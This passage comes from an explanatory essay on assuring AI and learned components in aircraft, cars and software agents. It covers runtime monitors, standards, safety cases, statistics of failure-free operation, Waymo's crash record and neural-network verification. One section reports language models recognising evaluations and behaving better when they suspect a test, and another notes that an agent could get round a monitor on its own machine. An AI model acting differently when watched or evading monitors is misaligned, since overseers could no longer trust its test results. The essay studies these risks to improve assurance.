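The fallback is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current position, and h is, roughly, the smallest margin to any limit during the turn. β sets how sharply the fallback's share of control grows as h shrinks. If, for illustration, h is in feet and β is 0.01, the fallback has less than 1% of the control when the turn would clear every limit by 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet, and all of it at zero. The pilot can therefore fly along the edge of the permitted region for as long as necessary.

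In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 tests over five flights and tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and kept it out of forbidden airspace when the pilot banked hard towards the boundary. But when the pilot pulled back hard on the stick, the measured load exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had limited the command to 4 g, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the program's model of it.

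Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes and suggest a wider margin or a better model. The overshoots were harmless, but the guarantee held only as far as the model was accurate, as with any proof about a model. Guardrails also began to intervene rather far above the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards it.

The flights also do not show how Guardrails would work with a neural network in place of the pilot. However, a hostile pilot is a demanding test, and the proof applies whether a person or a program gives the commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had applied a related safety filter to a neural network flying a model of the X-62A, but only in simulation.

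### Limits on where a system may work

Engineers can also limit the use of a learned component to a set of conditions called its operational design domain. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, gives a strict example. The aircraft would fly only in clear weather, between set altitudes, in a formation of two, with no opponent, and in scenarios that the team had planned and simulated in advance. These limits left the engineers with far fewer situations to analyse.

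The vehicle also has to detect when it has left its domain. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, note that ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, covers both this detection and the safe fallback that should follow. Rain and nightfall are fairly easy to detect, but a city-wide power failure is harder because a single car encounters only one dark traffic signal at a time. That is presumably why Waymo gave its fleet information about regional outages after the blackout in San Francisco.

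### Standards for aircraft

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has developed an approach called learning assurance. Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to requirements, so developers supply evidence about how they produced the weights. They specify the data needed for the operational design domain, show that the data are complete and representative, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They record how they trained the network and test it, then test it again on the aircraft's computer, because converting a network to run on different hardware can change its behaviour.

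*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes learning assurance as one of EASA's expectations, along with an analysis of the system's trustworthiness, attention to human factors and measures to reduce the remaining risk. These measures can include runtime monitoring.

EASA published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024 and was planning a third, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. In November 2025 it opened its first consultation on formal rules (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would add the general framework to the rules for each area of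 aviation.

SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE are writing a more detailed joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the seventh draft, describes a cautious standard. Developers must first assess the worst effect a failure could have. They cannot use the standard if the component needs more than Level C assurance, the middle of the five levels in DO-178C. The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and the learning must end before the system goes into service. Developers must state requirements for the network's performance and the quality of its data, then show that the finished network meets them.

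SAE and EUROCAE hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027, so the first issue of the standard would not cover networks like those on the XQ-58A, which learned from rewards.

The restriction to Level C still leaves room for learned components, because engineers can enclose a Level C component in a more trusted one. Sha describes airliners whose flight-guidance software is too complex to certify above Level C. This software sends commands to a Level A autopilot, which has to keep the aircraft safe whatever those commands are. A neural network could replace the guidance software in the same arrangement, choosing the route, for example, while conventional software kept the aircraft within its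 limits.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues when an industry needs guidance before it can agree on a full standard. It extends existing car-safety standards to learned components. Manufacturers have to derive safety requirements for the AI from the hazards of the vehicle, manage the data throughout its use, test the component against its requirements, and monitor it after release. They then have to combine this evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

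UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL, an American safety organisation, first published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case and gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the case must address. It also calls for independent assessment, and for measurements during operation that would reveal if an assumption in the case were false. It sets no driving test or maximum crash rate. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

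A company could follow UL 4600 carefully and still have a car that performs badly, if it argued its case poorly and the assessor missed the flaw. But a fixed driving test would soon be out of date, and developers could train their networks to pass it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. A fragment for the car with the braking monitor might look like this, with invented test results:

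| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry roads in daylight, at up to 20 metres per second, the car will not hit a stationary object in its lane |
| Argument | The monitor brakes at the first reading below 50.3 metres. Even if that reading is 5 metres too long and the car has moved 2 metres since the last check, it still has the 43.3 metres it needs |
| Evidence | A proof of the monitor's code; 500 braking tests, the weakest at 6.4 metres per second every second; 10,000 distance readings, none more than 4 metres too long |
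| Counter-argument | Nearly all the readings were of parked cars. The error may be much larger for a low, empty trailer |

The developer could answer the counter-argument by testing with trailers or by adding a sensor that detects them reliably. It could also narrow the claim to objects above a certain height, but then the case would no longer cover roads where someone might park a low trailer. Without the counter-argument, the fragment would look complete, since every figure in the evidence is better than the argument requires.

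*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes real projects that built such arguments. One concerned a drone that inspects underground mines without satellite navigation. The engineers identified hazards ranging from hitting a wall to starting a fire, and centred their work on a fallback in which the drone retraces its path and lands. Another project, on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, used a diagram to break its main objective into smaller ones. The engineers verified parts of the neural network that interprets the sonar and added runtime monitoring.

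A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have exposed the fault. The team that wrote the aircraft's actual safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A team that sets out to show a system is safe tends to collect evidence that it is, so independent reviewers have to look for counter-arguments.

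By 2025 AI developers had begun to write safety cases or similar reports for their most capable models. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. In these reports, developers generally claim that a particular use of a model is very unlikely to cause a particular kind of catastrophe. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for such a claim into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm, that controls around it would prevent the harm, or that it would behave well even if it had the opportunity to cause harm. The fourth kind, intended for the future, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. The argument from controls is closest to runtime assurance. An argument from incapability may be easier to support with tests, but it no longer holds when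 a more capable model arrives.

### What the enclosure depends on

Runtime assurance needs a safe state that the fallback can reach. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot, so the level turn in Guardrails only gains time until the pilot chooses another course. A state may also be safe for one system but dangerous for others, as when a stopped robotaxi blocks a fire engine.

This approach also needs sensors that engineers can trust. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements. Runtime monitors detected faults that the engineers deliberately introduced. But the limits of the physical hardware caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

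Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest a partial answer in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Large neural networks would describe the surroundings explicitly, such as by giving each pedestrian's position, with a stated uncertainty, and would have to report "unknown" when their assumptions failed. A Simplex layer would then determine whether the system could continue, and the monitor could become more conservative as the uncertainty rose. The design would not help if the network missed an object while reporting high confidence. Zheng and colleagues present it as a research agenda, not a tested system.

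Finally, engineers have to be able to state the limit. Height, speed and distance suit the method because a simple program can compare them with a number. For a network that looks for tumours in scans, the main danger is a wrong answer, and a monitor that could recognise every wrong answer would be a better tumour detector than the network. Even where the limit is clear, the enclosure guarantees only what the fallback can deliver, so a car with a bad driving network and a good monitor would be safe but would brake much of the time.

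### Agents that work through software

A language-model agent might pay a company's invoices or maintain its databases. Such an agent is easier to monitor in one respect, because the monitor can read its commands exactly, whereas fog or spray can obscure a physical sensor's view. But a command may reveal little about its effects. For example, a command to run a script is only as safe as the script, which the agent may have just written.

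Stopping is not always safe either. If an agent halts halfway through converting a database, some records may be in a format that other programs cannot read. Engineers can have the agent work on a disposable copy, or group its changes so that all of them take effect or none do. For such work, the recoverable region is the set of states that the engineers can still undo. No fallback can take back a payment or an email, so the monitor has to check these before the agent acts. Al-Refai and colleagues identify irreversible actions, along with errors that build up over many steps, as risks that a model answering a single question does not pose.

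Some limits are easy to state. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments, and a separate program refuses any above £500. The agent could still pay £2,000 in four parts, so the program also needs a daily limit, perhaps £1,000. Together, these limits cap the company's daily loss but don't ensure that the agent pays the right people. The agent could send £1,000 to a fraudster every day without exceeding either limit.

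Sha's requirement that the complex part not corrupt the monitor is also harder to meet. The patient with the morphine button cannot reprogram the pump, but an agent that programs well may find a way around a monitor on the same computer. Engineers can put the monitor on a separate machine and withhold the passwords that would let the agent change it. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed proposals for agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing, and communication networks, and found only limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring in all four fields.

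A simple program can enforce firm limits on an agent's file access, spending and network connections. Nobody has written a comparable rule for determining whether an agent has misled a customer or deleted something a colleague still needed, so a company that gives an agent work where it could do either has to judge the agent largely by its past behaviour.

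## The case for trusting tests and the operating record

People often trust things they do not understand because of how those things have performed. Doctors recommended aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. A driving examiner cannot inspect a 17-year-old's brain, so the examiner watches the candidate drive. Insurers charge the new driver according to the accidents of similar people. Supporters of the operating record would judge learned components the same way. The developer tests a system in simulation, releases it to a few users and watches what happens. The developer withdraws the system if it does badly and expands the service as good results accumulate.

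This approach needs neither a complete specification nor a mathematical model of the streets, because real streets supply the situations, including those nobody thought of. A crash rate also covers the whole car, including the network, sensors, brakes and remote staff. The main difficulty is that the worst failures are rare, so it takes a very long time for a good record to prove much about them.

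### Release in stages

Testing starts in simulation because crashes there hurt nobody. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that surrounds the tested car with lifelike traffic instead of running it through scripted scenes. In about 6,000 runs, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed roughly once every 240 miles. That is more than 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison, even though the planner was given the true positions of everything around it. A result this bad is informative even if the simulator is wrong by a factor of ten. A good result would be less informative, because an error of that size could hide a dangerous car.

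The developer then tries the system on real roads with a safety driver, removes the driver from a few cars in a small area, and adds cars and districts over time. Companies that run online services use the same method, called a canary release. Suppose a payment service handles 10 million requests a day and fails on one in 1,000. Unknown to its engineers, a new version fails on two in 1,000. They send it 1% of the requests and count about 200 failures in a day, where the old version would have produced about 100, give or take 10 or 20. They switch back that evening. The trial has caused about 100 extra failures, whereas a full release would have caused 10,000 extra a day.

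Rollback works well here because a customer can retry a failed payment. Nobody can undo a car crash, so an operator does better to restrict the service before one happens. In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix and other cities until it had improved how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data*, an Arizona newspaper report on the company's record. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company seems to have acted on a warning there rather than a crash.

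Some researchers also argue that waiting has drawbacks. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, weigh the risk of releasing cars early against what developers learn from having them on the road, and find that a small short-term risk may lead to a larger long-term gain. The gain depends on how quickly the cars improve after release, which nobody knows in advance.

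### How much failure-free operation is enough

Suppose every hour of operation is an independent trial with the same small probability of failure, p. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, an engineer needs enough hours that a system with rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of surviving them:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

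The last step works because ln 0.05 is nearly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and it applies only when there have been no failures. After one failure the 3 becomes 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To measure its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same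 100 cars.

The average human driver may also be too easy a target. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* cites an estimate by Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that sober and alert drivers travel about 200 million miles per death. The table applies the rule of three to this and other targets. The serious-injury rate is Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities, and one failure in a billion hours is the usual limit for a fault that could destroy an airliner.

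| Target | Failure rate | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injury or death, human drivers in Waymo's cities | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles |
| Road deaths, all American drivers | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Road deaths, unimpaired drivers | 1 per 200 million miles | 600 million miles |
| Catastrophic equipment failure in an airliner | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

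Three billion hours is about 342,000 years of flying for one aircraft, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 that never lands.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly" because nothing limits a fleet to 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but those 100,000 cars would be in public use. Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could demonstrate before release, and their answer still holds for deaths.

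### The 1993 arguments against testing alone

Two papers published in 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing could show the reliability that airliners need. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that is allowed to fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Butler and Finelli then examined the shortcuts engineers had proposed.

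One shortcut is to fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers repair it, and read the final rate from the curve. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1% after several repairs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail. Faster testing helps only with slow systems, and even if a version received one input a minute and testers could run it at 1,000 times normal speed, the last fault would take 42 years to appear.

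Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail together is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

If the versions fail independently, a system that executes once a second would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers could check each version's failure rate of one in a million fairly quickly. But if all the versions fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once every few hundred hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent versions would, presumably because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Testers also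 can't confirm independence at this level of reliability. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a century and would probably see no joint failure.

The warning applies to learned components too. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both fail to detect the same low trailer, so a developer cannot multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

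Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London, who wrote the other paper, asked how far a period of good operation should change what engineers already believe. On one common way of representing complete ignorance at the start, the chance that a system will run for another s hours after t hours without failure is:

P = t / (t + s)

A perfect month therefore supports only an even chance of another, and a one in 121 chance that the next ten years will be perfect. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Standards-writers have partly accepted this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but says that demonstrating ultra-high reliability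 that way is difficult.

The papers imply only that the makers of airliner software must have some other reason to trust it before passengers board, not that it is unreliable. They are less discouraging about cars. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the American death rate is about one death in 3.7 million hours of driving. That is about 270 times as frequent as one failure in a billion hours, and a large fleet can drive enough miles to check it.

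### What prior evidence can add

Strigini returned to the subject in a December 2025 message that Jones quotes. He defended Kalra and Paddock's calculation but thought its starting point unrealistic, because no company would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe. He and his colleagues therefore ask how far driving can increase the confidence that those reasons already justify.

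Suppose engineers think an aircraft system is 90% likely to fail only once in a billion hours, and 10% likely to have a hidden flaw that would make it fail once in a million. A test programme of 10,000 hours without failure lowers the probability of the flaw only to 9.9%, because even a flawed system would very probably have survived it. After a million hours without failure, the probability is still about 4%. Ten million hours practically rule the flaw out, but by then the system has been carrying passengers for years.

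Before release, the engineers' confidence rests almost entirely on their reasons for saying 90%. A proof can be a good reason if its assumptions hold. It may also divide the claim into parts that engineers can test. If they have proved the code of a car's braking monitor correct, they can concentrate their tests on the sensors and the brakes. But if the driving network and the monitor each fail once in 10,000 hours, they fail together once in 100 million hours only if their failures are independent, and fog could cause both to fail.

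Evidence from simulation also depends on where the scenarios come from. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver in turn. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but people had caused every crash in the study, so it cannot reveal a new kind of crash that only a computer would cause.

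### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The company compares their crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Because crowded districts have more crashes, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. For its own cars, it counts every crash that hurt anyone or set off an airbag, whoever was at fault.

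The most recent peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists, published by its own researchers in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. It divided crashes into eleven types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Intersection crashes with injuries were 96% lower (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Suspected serious injuries were 85% lower, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

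Waymo's latest data cover almost five times the distance. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human benchmark as exact.

| Crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
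| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The reductions are too large for chance to explain, so the choice of comparison group matters more than the statistics. The human average includes drunk drivers. In the figures Kalra and Paddock used, alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If the same share of serious crashes involved alcohol, removing those crashes from the benchmark would leave about 34, and Waymo's three would still be 91% fewer. Removing the allowance for unreported injuries lowers the injury reduction from 82% to about 74%. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes how many miles people drive at night.

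Other organisations have found broadly similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, judged for itself which reported robotaxi crashes an ordinary driver would have taken to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% lower. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety equipment.

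The institute's results differed a lot between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* puts the reduction at 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though on a small sample. Waymo's page shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures needn't conflict, because the institute's includes many minor collisions and Waymo's does not, but quoting only one gives a rather different impression of the same cars. The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, since no other company publishes its driverless mileage and none is required to.

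Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to support a statistical conclusion about deaths. Their total is close to Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died when another car hit him and drove away. Counting this death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same method. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes freeways and counts all traffic deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts fatal crashes involving its own cars. Waymo itself says it has too few miles, and it does not publish a separate figure for deaths. The serious-injury result makes a lower death rate likely but does not show how much lower.

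### The school buses

American drivers have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights. In September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a bus that had stopped to let children off. The Austin school district then checked its bus cameras, and by late November it had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, including some after Waymo said it had changed the software. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles by updating their software. The district reported more illegal passes after the recall, and federal accident investigators opened their own inquiry in January 2026.

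None of these passes injured anyone, so none appears in a table of injuries. Waymo's crash rate would have been just as low if its cars had ignored every school bus in Austin and, by luck, never crashed. The operating record did expose the problem, but through cameras that the school district had installed to catch human drivers. Operators can also track near misses and broken traffic laws, and Waymo's sensors could presumably have recorded every pass. But somebody has to think of each measure first and know how often the situation arises. Nobody can calculate a rate from the district's 19 passes without knowing how many times Waymo's cars stopped properly.

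Rolling back to an older version of the software would not have helped if that version had the same fault, and Waymo needed more than one attempt to correct the new version. A developer can test a fix on recordings of past cases, but still has to show that it works when a vehicle encounters another bus.

### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that the system doesn't change while the miles are counted. Waymo updates its software regularly, so no single version has driven 271.3 million miles. Strictly speaking, an engineer should restart the count after each update.

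Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version drives 24 million miles. Showing that a version causes no more serious injuries than human drivers takes 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, so the company would not know this until more than halfway to the next update. Showing the same for deaths would take far more than 24 million miles.

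Pooling all the versions gives more miles but can hide a recent change. If older versions had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 250 million miles, and the latest has twice that rate over 20 million, the pooled rate rises only to 0.64. Waymo acknowledges that it pools its releases, but says vehicle-safety researchers have long done the same, even combining emergency-braking systems from different manufacturers. It adds that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so quickly.

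That reply is reasonable for the question of whether the programme as a whole has reduced injuries. For the next update, the company relies on tests and a safety case completed before release, with the older miles as prior evidence. Those miles show that the company's way of choosing updates has worked so far, which is a good reason to expect the next one to be safe if it is chosen in the same way. Passengers reason similarly about an airline that buys a new type of aircraft. In both cases, confidence should be weaker after a big change than after a small one. Strigini and his colleagues have tried to calculate how much weaker, but he reports that strong claims remain hard to prove.

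### When the surroundings change

A record also applies only to conditions like those that produced it. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in places with hardly any snow and excludes freeways. It is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform on a freeway in Minnesota, however many miles they drive in Phoenix.

Operators can handle this by treating each new place as a new test. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of the comparison because the cars there had driven too few miles, even though they had no reported crashes. By June 2026 they had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and drivers with average human risk would have had none about 15% of the time, so the 100% reduction reported on the company's page is weak evidence. The Los Angeles record is much stronger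 evidence, because the cars there had no serious crashes over 67 million miles and human drivers would have had about ten.

Rare events that affect many cars at once are harder to assess, because the cars are not independent trials. If 1,000 cars running the same software drive through a blackout like San Francisco's in December 2025, the operator has evidence from only one blackout. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet gets stuck in fewer than one blackout in ten would take about 30 blackouts without trouble. No operator can wait for that many, so simulation and drills have to supply most of the evidence for such events.

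### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations also assume that the system behaves in a test as it would in use, which engineers have long known can be false. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

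Language models learn what tests look like without being programmed to, because tests appear in their training text. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges and 50% for guessing.

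Models also write, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 58% of cases when Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined it before its release in September 2025. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 was 22%. Sonnet 4.5 also deceived less often, but Apollo could not tell whether it was better behaved or just more aware of the test. When Anthropic, which makes both models, tried suppressing the internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion, bad behaviour increased in some of the tests, so the suspicion was probably responsible for part of the good result. Apollo saw so much of this awareness when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026 that it gave no formal assessment, because it did not expect to learn much without a lot more work.

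A small change to the rule of three shows how much damage recognition can do. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability q when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the testers see misbehaviour in only (1 − a)q of them. After n tests without a failure, they can therefore conclude only that:

q < 3 / ((1 − a)n)

If a model passes 3,000 tests and recognises none of them as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000. If it recognises 58% of them, the limit rises to about one in 420, which is still useful. At 99%, the limit is one in 10. If it recognises all of them, the results set no limit, and more tests of the same kind would add nothing.

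Apollo's 58% does not measure a, however, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, or mention the possibility and behave no differently. The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise each test. Tests of serious misconduct are often the least realistic, since few real users leave a model alone with evidence of fraud and an easy way to hide it. If one detail reveals that all of them are tests, the results are no longer independent, and 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than one.

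Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building tests from records of real work. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. The second method is more promising because the operating record consists of the cases people want to know about. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test must also behave well in use if it can never tell the two apart. But a developer can collect this record only for opportunities it has already given the model. For example, a record of 100,000 small invoices paid correctly does not cover what an agent would do with the password to the company's main account.

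## Whether the wanted behaviour can be written down

Somebody has to define what looking after a company's main account well means before the company can tell whether an agent has done it. A proof or a monitor also needs such a definition. How much of it anyone can write for a learned component depends largely on what the component's inputs represent. Engineers can specify a good deal about how a network should behave when it receives distances and speeds, but far less when it receives pixels or sentences.

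### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove about a neural network is local robustness. For a network f, an input x and a small distance ε, it requires:

label(f(x′)) = label(f(x)) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The specification requires every input within distance ε of x to get the same label as x. For pictures, the distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. If ε is one step, each value can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, which allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. That is too many to test one by one, but a single proof can cover them all.

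The formula does not describe what is in the picture. A network that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, and does the same for every nearby picture, is locally robust even though its label is wrong. Researchers therefore usually start from pictures that people have labelled, and require the network to give the correct label. Even then, the proof covers only those pictures and the ones near them. If the pedestrian stands slightly further to the left, many colour values change by much more than one step, and the proof no longer applies.

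Making a network provably robust also lowers its accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six networks that Kaulen trained to make robustness easier to prove. The table shows three of them.

| Pictures | Allowed change per colour value | Correct label | Correct label and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
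| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained only for accuracy label well over 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Supporters of learning can fairly say that requiring proof made the verified networks much less accurate, and that the property proved was modest.

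### Collision advice for unmanned aircraft

The best-known proofs about a learned component concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 networks from an early prototype. Each network takes five numbers describing the other aircraft's position and the courses and speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

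Engineers had trained these networks to reproduce a large table of scores. They had calculated the scores from a model of how aircraft move and the penalties they assigned to collisions and needless alarms. The table already set out the wanted behaviour, and the networks were a compressed copy of it. Few learned components have such a complete reference.

One property is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Engineers can turn "close" and "on a collision course" into ranges for the five inputs. The Reluplex solver then searches those ranges for a counterexample, an input for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score and is therefore reported.

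The difficulty comes from the network's 300 ReLU nodes. A ReLU leaves a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the solver knew which case applied at every node, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method could settle the question quickly. But 300 nodes with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them:

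1. It represents each node by two variables, the value before the ReLU and the value after it, and lets them disagree at first.
2. It uses the simplex method to look for values that satisfy the linear equations and the stated ranges.
3. It picks a node whose two values break the ReLU rule and corrects them, which may put other values out of range.
4. If correcting a node does not settle it, the solver tries the positive and negative cases separately.
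5. If all the rules eventually hold, the solver has found a counterexample. If every case leads to a contradiction, there is none, and the property is proved.

Suppose a network has two nodes, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and outputs a − b, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs from 0 to 1. Since x is never negative in that range, a equals x and b is zero, so the output is x and the claim holds. The input range alone determines which case of each max applies. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), which used the Reluplex solver, Reluplex can often disregard many of the ReLU rules in this way.

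Katz and colleagues proved the collision-course property and several others, which disproves the claim that nobody can verify a learned component. Their result fits best with the view that engineers should specify limits, because the property rules out one dangerous answer without specifying which turn the network should advise. A network that satisfies the property could still advise turning the wrong way.

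### How large a network the tools can handle

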